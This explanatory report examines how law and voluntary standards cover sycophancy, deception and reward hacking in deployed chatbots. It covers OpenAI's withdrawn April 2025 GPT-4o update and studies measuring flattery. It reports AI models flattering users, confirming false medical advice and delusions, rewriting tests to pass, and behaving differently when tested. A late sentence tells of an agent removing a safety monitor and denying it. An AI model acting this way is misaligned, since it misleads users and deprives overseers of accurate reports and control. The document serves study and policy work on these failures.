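# Legal and voluntary duties to monitor and correct sycophancy, deception and reward hacking in deployed AI systems

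## Behavioural failures and the parts of a duty

Governments and standards bodies have begun to place duties on the companies that build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems in public use. Typically a company has to keep its system safe, accurate, reliable and robust, monitor how it performs, and correct it when it goes wrong. Most of the drafters had wrong predictions, crashes and attacks in mind. Chatbots can also go wrong by flattering users, misleading people, or gaming the tests developers use to score them, and it is much less clear that the duties cover those failures.

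In an invented example, a user with flu asks a chatbot whether antibiotics will help. The chatbot correctly answers that they won't, because a virus causes flu and antibiotics act on bacteria. The user objects that antibiotics cleared up the same illness last winter. The chatbot then apologises for the confusion, agrees that antibiotics work on some kinds of flu, and adds that the tablets left over from last winter should be fine.

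In this exchange, the chatbot gave up a correct answer although the user offered no good evidence against it. No software had crashed, and nobody had attacked the system. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) reports that AI assistants sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one when given a similar objection ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), even after stating high confidence in the correct answer.

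### Four kinds of failure

A behavioural failure is a pattern in how a model acts that its developer did not intend and that occurs without a crash or an attack. For example, a chatbot might give in to most users who push back. One bad answer is not enough to show a pattern, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or of their interests. Agreement alone isn't proof of sycophancy, because a chatbot should back down when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count only inappropriate agreement, where the model endorses a claim or a self-assessment that called for correction or pushback. Under this definition, somebody has to judge the user's claim first. Their grading scheme uses seven labels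 to do this, including "contested", "unverifiable" and one for religious or value-based claims. A regulator who wants to enforce a rule against flattery will also have to make these judgments.

Deception is behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in users, developers or overseers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, which also requires the false beliefs to serve some goal. Without that requirement, an investigator does not have to prove what goal a model had. In the flu exchange, the user supplied the false belief and the chatbot confirmed it, so sycophancy is the better name, though the two overlap. If the chatbot refused to confirm false beliefs whenever a conversation looked like a developer's test, but still confirmed them for ordinary users, the developer would wrongly believe that the problem had gone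 away. That would be a clear case of deception. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists detecting such behaviour as an unsolved problem in monitoring deployed systems.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure that developers use to train or test a model, without doing what they wanted the measure to capture. A standard example is a coding agent that makes a failing test pass by rewriting the test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true objective, which developers care about but cannot observe directly, from a proxy score, which they build from human ratings, AI judges or automatic checks. Reward hacking occurs when training pushes a model towards outputs that raise the proxy score while performance on the true objective gets worse. This is an instance of Goodhart's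 law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wang and colleagues count sycophancy as a reward hack, since agreeing with a rater is often easier than being right. They also review evidence that models that learn harmless-looking shortcuts can go on to deceive the people overseeing them.

Three more familiar problems look similar from outside. Hallucination is false or misleading information that a model presents as fact. Anyone who read only the chatbot's second answer would think it was a hallucination. Asking the question again without the objection shows the difference, because a sycophantic model then answers correctly, while a model that hallucinates about flu still gets it wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) make the same distinction in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where they exclude errors that arise even when the user has signalled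 no belief.

Bias, in the sense of a systematic skew in data, institutions or human judgement, tends to push a model's answers in a consistent direction, whereas sycophancy pushes them toward whatever view the user already leans to. The same chatbot can reassure one person that a vaccine is safe and agree with the next that it is dangerous, and an audit that averaged the two conversations might find nothing wrong. Misuse requires a person who means to do harm. The flu patient wanted to get well, so a filter that looks for dangerous intentions would find none.

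### How training produces flattery

A developer can produce a chatbot that gives up right answers without meaning to. A likely source is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices as a score, and developers then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. If raters lean towards answers that take the user's side, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the adjustment amplifies that tendency. Shapira and colleagues prove that, when the adjustment is light, whether agreement with a user's false belief rises on a given question depends on whether agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. On their account, the flattery comes from the raters' preferences, and the reward model is working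 properly when it reproduces them. "Unintended" must therefore mean that the behaviour departs from what the developer wanted the model to do, as with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, even if the developer caused the behaviour and could have foreseen it. A company that deliberately builds a flattering chatbot because flattery keeps people talking has made a product decision, and only a duty that covers intended behaviour would apply to it.

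It is less clear how much flattery this mechanism explains. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the top-scoring reply from increasingly large pools of candidates, flattery became more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. Sharma and colleagues had earlier found, in preference data from the AI company Anthropic, that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater would choose, although raters also favoured truthful answers.

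Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta re-examined Anthropic's data, along with two other collections, and found a weaker preference for agreeable answers. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent. In a newer collection from five countries, the two shares were almost equal. The preference for agreeable answers was often strongest when the user was right, and agreement does no harm in those cases.

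They found two other sources of flattery. One is the AI judge, a model that grades answers in place of human raters. The team chose twenty values, such as supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour flattery, and trained a small model on the judges' grades. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of cases when the grading instructions stressed those values and in 36.9 per cent when the instructions played them down. The other source is personalisation. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models. The profiles were synthetic, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain. This may still be the most awkward finding for duties that apply after release, because it suggests that a company could make its chatbot more sycophantic by adding a memory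 feature, without retraining, and that tests of the model alone would not show the change.

### Accuracy, reliability, robustness and safety

Many of the duties name the qualities a system must have but not the failures. The standard definitions of these qualities come from ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a general information technology vocabulary from two international standards organisations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopts their wording, with slight changes, in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its framework for managing AI risk.

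Accuracy is "closeness of results of observations, computations, or estimates to the true values", or to values that people accept as true. On its face, this definition covers the chatbot's second answer about flu, which was false. But a tester who asks each question once, in neutral terms, will record a correct answer and miss the failure. NIST advises that test sets should represent the conditions of expected use, which surely include users who argue back, but testers have to think of including them. Accuracy also doesn't apply to praise for a bad poem or a reckless business plan, because there is no true value to compare it with. It misses deception by selective truth too, because each statement may be correct. Reward hacking is even harder to detect by measuring accuracy, because a model that games an accuracy benchmark gets a high score on it.

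Reliability is the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given time and under given conditions. Whether a behaviour is a reliability failure therefore depends on what the developer's specification requires. If it prohibits the model from abandoning a correct answer without new evidence, the flu exchange is a reliability failure. Deception and reward hacking would also count if the specification prohibited them. If the specification requires only high user ratings and a quick response, a chatbot that flatters every user is still reliable under this definition.

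Robustness is the "ability of a system to maintain its level of performance" in varied circumstances. Of the four definitions, this one fits the exchange best, because the question stayed the same and performance fell when the user objected. In principle, it also covers a model that behaves well under test and badly in use, though a tester who sees only the test will not find the drop. It misses flattery that never varies, because a chatbot that praises every essay in every setting has maintained its level of performance, even if that level is poor. For the same reason, it misses a reward hack that works everywhere.

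Safety means that a system should not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers "human life, health, property, or the environment". This definition is based on consequences, so any of the failures can count if it leads to a listed harm. The advice about leftover tablets probably qualifies. Giving a user a false belief about history or an inflated opinion of a manuscript does not. A model's cheating on its developer's tests does not qualify either, unless it leads to something dangerous.

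Other documents use the same words differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines robustness as behaving safely across a wide range of circumstances, and it considers a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, without listing protected interests. A system that constantly flatters users could fail both definitions while meeting ISO's, so it matters which definitions a law or contract adopts.

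### Taking a duty apart

A reader can compare duties by asking the same five questions about each. Suppose the flu chatbot runs in a pharmacy chain's app and uses a model built by an AI laboratory.

1. Whom does the duty bind? It could be the laboratory, the pharmacy chain or both. EU law separates the provider, which develops a system or model (or has someone else develop it) and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses a system under its own authority in a professional capacity. US state chatbot laws speak of the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users.
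2. Which systems does it cover? The EU's AI Act has a set of duties for high-risk systems, which are those in listed uses such as hiring or marking exams and those built into certain regulated products. Several other laws cover companion chatbots, conversational systems able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship. A pharmacy assistant might fall outside both.
3. What triggers it? Post-market monitoring, the planned collection and analysis of data on how a system performs after release, goes on whether or not anything has happened. Other duties wait for a serious incident, an event grave enough that the law requires a report to an authority. Each law sets its own threshold, and a user who swallows old antibiotics and recovers is unlikely to meet a high one.
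4. What must the company do? It may have to gather data, report, warn users, repair the model or withdraw it. A duty to report a failure does not by itself oblige anyone to repair it.
5. Does a behavioural failure count? The answer often depends on a single word. "Malfunction", as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, includes any failure to operate as the developer or user intended that leads to incorrect or harmful output, which takes in the flu exchange easily. Whether flattery is an "error" under the EU's high-risk rules is much harder to answer.

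The fourth question involves two kinds of duty. An output duty concerns what the system produces. For example, a law might forbid a chatbot to confirm false medical claims, and a transcript would be enough to prove a breach. A process duty concerns what the company does, such as testing, keeping logs or following a monitoring plan. The pharmacy chain could comply with a process duty by carrying out every step of its plan, even if its chatbot went on recommending old antibiotics.

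Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, defend the process approach, which they call management-based regulation. They argue that fixed barriers are unrealistic for AI and that flexible oversight by the companies themselves will work better. This argument has some merit for behavioural failures, because an output rule can forbid only what its drafters described, whereas a company that monitors its system properly may notice a failure that no legislator had heard of. The weakness is that a company may not monitor properly. Coglianese and Crum themselves write that a leash protects other people only while someone keeps a firm grip on it. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories and place sycophancy under human factors, meaning how people and the system interact, and deceptive behaviour under security. A company that monitored only whether its chatbot stayed online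 and kept answering questions could miss both.

Duties also differ in how specific they are. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) draws this contrast between rule-based and principle-based regulation. "Be safe" and "never recommend a prescription drug" are both output duties, but only the second lets a company know in advance whether it has complied.

Lastly, they differ in legal force. An authority or a court can enforce a binding law, but the ISO vocabulary and the NIST framework are voluntary, and a company that ignores them breaks no law by that alone. A contract can make a voluntary standard compulsory between its parties. EU law also gives legal effect to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards, by presuming that a company that follows them complies with the law. A company may prove compliance some other way, but the presumption gives it a strong reason to follow the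 standard. If the standard's tests never include a user who argues back, many companies will have no legal reason to add one.

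## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a much fuller one on 2 May. The second describes the release process in more detail than companies usually do, and shows how the behavioural failure got past each of OpenAI's checks.

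The update changed GPT-4o, which OpenAI had offered in ChatGPT since May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they expected. Late that night they rewrote parts of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to soften the worst effects. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

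OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them. Bloomberg reported the exchange, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* quotes it. Encouraging someone to starve endangers their health, so at least some of the updated model's answers were safety failures even under ISO's narrow definition.

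### The standard OpenAI had already published

OpenAI had already identified flattery as a fault before it released the update. Since May 2024 it had published a Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* covered an expanded 63-page edition from February 2025 that was already meant to reduce sycophancy. The edition in force on the day of release was dated 11 April 2025, two weeks earlier, and had a section headed "Don't be sycophantic".

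In that section, OpenAI (2025) says that when a question is objective, the facts in the answer should not change with the user's phrasing, and the model should not change its stance solely to agree. When a question is subjective, such as a request to critique a poem, the model should act as a "firm sounding board" and not as "a sponge that doles out praise". A neighbouring section rules out even white lies. For example, if a user who has cheated on a partner asks whether the partner will forgive them, the model may not simply promise forgiveness.

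In a subtler worked example, a user offers a definition of the electoral college and adds that the definition seems "kind of bad". OpenAI marks the reply "No, I think it's a great definition!" as sycophantic, even though it contradicts the user. A test that only counted how often a model agrees with people would score that reply as independent.

OpenAI had thus written down the kind of requirement that ISO's definition of reliability depends on, and it conceded that the Spec "explicitly discourages" what the update did. On that reading, the update was a reliability failure, regardless of how much flattery is too much in general. However, OpenAI classed the requirement as a user-level default, which explicit instructions from a user or a developer can override. A business that built a product on GPT-4o and instructed it to flatter customers effusively would not have been breaking the Spec.

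### What changed in training

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was brief. The company said it had tried to make the default personality more intuitive, but had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and ended up with answers that were supportive but disingenuous. The developer Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin" and much preferred OpenAI's second one, which he compared to a good postmortem after a service outage, but for "an AI personality bug".

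The second account begins with how OpenAI updates a model. The company takes a pre-trained model, trains it on examples of ideal answers, and then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Spec, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

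OpenAI combined several changes in this update, partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably increased the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

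Changing the weights of reward signals can favour flattery without anyone deciding to reward it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a frank answer scores 9 out of 10 on the primary signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal carries 90 per cent of the weight and user ratings carry the rest, the frank answer wins by 8.6 to 6.3. If each carries 50 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 7, even though the scores on each signal are the same. OpenAI has not disclosed its real weights.

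The mechanism matches what Shapira and colleagues later proved, except that ordinary users took the place of paid raters. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a policy paper on the episode, likewise describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them.

It is uncertain how much each change contributed. In what it called an "early assessment", OpenAI said only that each change "may have played a part", and it reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. It was even more cautious about memory. It had seen stored information about a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiments with synthetic user profiles make a broad effect more plausible than it looked in 2025.

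### The checks before release

Flattery could have come to light at six points before the update reached the public.

The earliest chance to catch the problem came when OpenAI merged the changes. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. Each adjustment in this update had looked beneficial on its own. Comparing the combined model with versions that each had only one adjustment might have shown that the combined model was more flattering.

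OpenAI next ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions that involve no live users. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results "generally looked good". None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. A sycophancy test looks like the easiest safeguard OpenAI missed, because the Spec's rule about phrasing practically describes one. A tester would ask the same factual question neutrally and then with the user leaning each way, and compare the facts in the answers. Sharma and colleagues had published similar tests in 2023.

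Expert testers came closest to catching the problem. OpenAI has experienced model designers talk to each candidate model at length, in sessions it calls "vibe checks", to catch what automated tests miss. Some of them said that the new model "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, despite internal discussions of the risk, and some worried more about changes in tone and style. If someone had given them the sycophancy section of the Spec as a checklist, they might have identified the problem as sycophancy.

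The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, including questions about suicide and health. It used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. For the most powerful models, it added red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, and checks for catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons. Most of these tests did not cover sincere users who wanted encouragement for a bad idea.

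Finally, OpenAI ran a small A/B test, giving some users the new model and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the users seemed to like the update. This result was much less informative than it appeared, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings. It confirmed that the training had worked, but could not show whether users' approval was the right thing to train for.

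OpenAI had good test scores and a favourable user trial, but a few testers had raised "subjective flags". It launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

### Why the averages won

The scores and the testers' unease reflected different things. An aggregate score measures how people react overall, and most people probably do enjoy a slightly warmer chatbot. Flattery causes harm in fewer conversations, such as the one about hunger pangs, and the person in such a conversation may well press thumbs-up, in which case the harmful reply raises the average score. The harm can also take time to appear, and OpenAI admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

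The process also put the burden of proof on the testers who had concerns, though they had no measurement to set against the A/B test, no threshold that the model had failed, and no agreed name for what bothered them. To stop the launch, someone would have had to overrule favourable data on the basis of the testers' impressions. No test that could block the release measured flattery, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that managers ignored a test result showing it.

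OpenAI also lost some outside help because it expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. Its release notes also said too little about the changes, so users had to discover the chatbot's new personality themselves.

### The promises and what followed

On 29 April OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, steer its training and system prompts away from sycophancy, let more users test models before release, and offer a choice of default personalities. The 2 May list went further. OpenAI would:

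- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good;
- sometimes add an "alpha" phase for volunteers before release;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, with sycophancy among the things it checks before deployment;
- measure better how well models follow the Spec;
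- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

The first of these is a broad duty. It applies at every launch, explicitly covers behavioural failures and specifies what the company must do about them. But it binds only OpenAI, which can abandon it at any time, and it covers only launches. OpenAI set no threshold for withdrawing a model already in use, and gave only a general assurance that it would move quickly to fix problems.

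Some of OpenAI's follow-through is visible. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. By January 2026 users could choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI had also said that personal advice would become a more meaningful part of its safety work, and it later published figures on distressed users. The central promise is much harder to check, because the public may never hear about a launch that OpenAI blocks over a tester's misgivings.

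In April OpenAI withdrew only the update, and GPT-4o stayed in service. The company removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but users protested, and within days chief executive Sam Altman had restored it for paying users. According to OpenAI (2026), some subscribers had asked for more time to move their work over and preferred the older model's "conversational style and warmth". On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did so on that date.

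OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true figure may be higher, since OpenAI had claimed 500 million weekly users in April 2025. Small (2026), in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, counted more than 21,000 signatures on a petition to save the model and noted wrongful death suits that name the model. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust" and complained of too little notice (15 days).

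For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), two researchers coded 1,482 English posts from the first days of the August protest. Over 33 per cent of the posts described the chatbot as more than a tool and 22 per cent as a companion, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o model*, which names Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University as the researcher. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found emotional attachment in 78 per cent of Japanese posts and 38 per cent of English ones, but it covered only 150 posts in total. Much of the anger was about how OpenAI had behaved. In the much larger collection behind *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), posts about the company's response and trustworthiness were about as common as posts about people's experiences with the model, at roughly 15 per cent each.

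The protests don't prove that users wanted flattery, since many may simply have liked the way GPT-4o wrote. But they complicate any duty to correct a sycophantic model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. If so, a regulator that relied mainly on user complaints could find that most complainants wanted to keep the model it was worried about. Withdrawing a model can also distress users. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some could grieve as they would for a friend.

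After retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI continued to offer it through the API, the service other companies use to build on OpenAI's models, according to its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Free Press Journal had reported that developers would lose access too.

### The Model Spec in October 2026

OpenAI has kept the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the reason is that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

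OpenAI's updated Model Spec still objects to flattery. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer such a wish from what it thinks they want to hear. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new edition with the old and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. He quotes a passage warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities, which fairly describes what went wrong in April 2025. The same passage warns against the opposite mistake, in which a model privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they will probably regret it, but the user decides whether to send it.

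Two other changes in the new edition are relevant to flattery. The first is a set of rules for memory, which was suspected of contributing to the sycophancy in 2025. According to the summary in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model should not use stored information merely because it is available, and users should never have to wonder whether they would have had a better answer without personalisation. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style guidance and wants style to follow what people prefer. This could cause problems because praise is partly style and partly substance, and in 2025 some expert testers were paying attention to tone and style while the model was becoming sycophantic.

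The Spec is still a statement of intent. OpenAI has admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### What the law required in April 2025

No AI-specific law appears to have required OpenAI to withdraw the update. The EU's AI Act was in force, but its duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025, and those for high-risk systems were due later. Its ban on harmful manipulation had applied since February 2025, though penalties for breaking it were still months away. The ban covers subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, so it seems unlikely to cover a side effect that the company had not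 noticed. In the United States, New York's and California's laws on companion chatbots had not yet taken effect, and no federal statute required chatbot companies to monitor their models for flattery.

General law did apply. The EU's product safety regulation requires a manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall a consumer product that it has reason to believe is dangerous. This is the most likely source of a duty to withdraw the update, but a regulator would first have had to show that an online chatbot counts as a product under the regulation, and that this one was dangerous and not just flattering. US consumer protection law forbids unfair and deceptive practices. A regulator might have argued that OpenAI had publicly described a chatbot that does not flatter and then supplied one that did, but OpenAI could have answered that the Spec sets out aims and doesn't guarantee them. Negligence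 and product liability claims mostly lead to compensation after someone has been harmed, and they seldom force a company to change a product within days.

OpenAI therefore seems to have acted on its own judgement, under pressure from its users and from the standard it had published. If it had decided that the favourable ratings mattered more and left the update running, a regulator would have struggled to identify a rule it had broken.

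## How flattery is measured in deployed chatbots

A legal duty to monitor a chatbot is only as useful as the company's methods of detecting problems. OpenAI released a flattering model in April 2025 because none of the tests it relied on measured flattery. Researchers have since measured it by comparing chatbots with people, running experiments on users, and counting cases in real conversations. Their figures range from under 0.1 per cent to over 50 per cent, mostly because the studies count different things.

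### Chatbots compared with people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports the fullest comparison, covering 11 models from seven developers and 11,587 prompts. The researchers studied what they call social sycophancy, which includes approving of a user's actions or self-image as well as agreeing with stated facts. For example, the reply "You did what's right for you" flatters a user who has just written "I think I did something wrong".

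An AI judge, which the team checked against human raters, decided whether each reply explicitly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned to do. The endorsement rate is the share of approving replies among those that took a side. The team used three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 general requests for advice. People approved of the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so 48 per cent more.
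- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The team chose only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the author in 51 per cent of cases.
- 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models approved in 47 per cent of cases.

In one case The Decoder highlights, someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said the lack of bins was unfortunate.

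The study's main result is that models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. That figure is also the average of the percentage-point gaps of 48, 51 and 47, which suggests that it is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. The team selected the Reddit posts so that the human approval rate on them would be zero. The calculation also excludes replies that took no side, so the median model's rate on general advice is based on only 885 of 3,027 replies. The study shows that when chatbots take a side, they take the user's far too often, but it gives less evidence about how often they take a side.

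### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the team set up to approve or disapprove. The approving version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

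People who received approval rated themselves as more in the right, by 62 and 43 per cent in the imagined disputes and 25 per cent in the live chats. Their willingness to apologise or put things right was lower by 28, 21 and 10 per cent respectively. The live-chat results are probably the better guide to ordinary use, and the drop in willingness there was about half a point on a seven-point scale. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approval.

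These judgements did not differ significantly whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral, or whether participants were told it came from a person or an AI system. This weakens the case for any rule that tries to protect users by reminding them that they are talking to a machine.

The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite rather than flattery making them less so. A neutral condition would have been hard to build, because the team found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The experiments also measured people's stated intentions shortly afterwards but didn't check whether they apologised. Still, the effects appeared in all three experiments, and the team considers them serious enough to propose that regulators require behavioural audits before release. It calls sycophancy a "distinct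 and currently unregulated category of harm".

### Counting cases in real conversations

Only the companies hold enough conversations to show how often flattery occurs in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. A small model discarded conversations of little relevance, such as routine technical work. A larger model graded the risk, from none to severe, that each remaining conversation would distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from these grades and from machine-written summaries of groups of similar conversations.

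A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. The risk most often arose because Claude validated something the user already believed, and Claude rarely made something up outright. In one group of conversations, users described being watched or persecuted, and Claude's replies included "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and under 1 per cent of those on software.

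The 0.076 per cent figure covers only severe cases, so it is not a rate of flattery. Replies that were merely sycophantic were graded mild, and "severe" began with confirming a delusion or making things up. The grades are also rough. More than 95 per cent fell within one level of a human rater's, but the scale has only four levels, and a moderate case graded as severe still counts as within one level.

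Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counts sycophantic conversations more directly. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept roughly 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found 37,657 in which people wanted personal guidance. A classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

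Based on these findings, Anthropic added guidance data to the training of its next models and tested them on real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. A duty to monitor and correct would require roughly this process, although Anthropic followed it voluntarily and evaluated its own models.

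The same company thus published rates of 0.076 and 9 per cent within a few months. Part of the difference arises because the 9 per cent is a share of requests for guidance, which made up only 6 per cent of the later sample. Sycophantic conversations about guidance were therefore about 0.5 per cent of all conversations. The lower threshold probably explains most of the remaining difference. If a law required a company to report how often its chatbot flatters people without specifying what to count, the company could honestly report any of the three figures.

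OpenAI has counted users instead of conversations. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07 per cent of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, the figure that Sharma, McCain and colleagues cite, the first share is about 560,000 people and the other two are about 1.2 million each. These figures describe the state of the users, and ChatGPT may have answered many of them well. OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 cut the replies in live traffic that fell short of the company's guidelines by 65 to 80 per cent, but it didn't say how common such replies had been.

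Averages over all users also hide the worst cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which looks only at the chat logs of people in delusional spirals, reports that 37.5 per cent of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user. One message described a user's idea as the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

### Replaying conversations with a new model

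In 2026 OpenAI began publishing absolute rates of bad replies. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains how the company forecasts these rates before a model's release. It takes recent conversations, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another, which a third model grades. After release, OpenAI grades real replies the same way and compares the results with the forecast. The company used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

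Models rarely classify these replayed conversations as tests. GPT-5.2 did so for 5.1 per cent of them, close to the 5.4 per cent for real traffic, whereas it recognised nearly all conventional tests. The results are therefore less likely to reflect good behaviour that appears only when a model thinks it is being tested.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a technical paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, lists the 20 kinds of bad behaviour that OpenAI tracked. None covers sycophancy in general. The closest are replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, at 5 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and replies that encourage harmful dependence on the chatbot, at 32 per 100,000. The paper covers deception much more fully, and deception was more common. The model presented something as true although its own written reasoning indicated otherwise in 322 replies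 per 100,000, and it misstated or invented a tool's results in 207.

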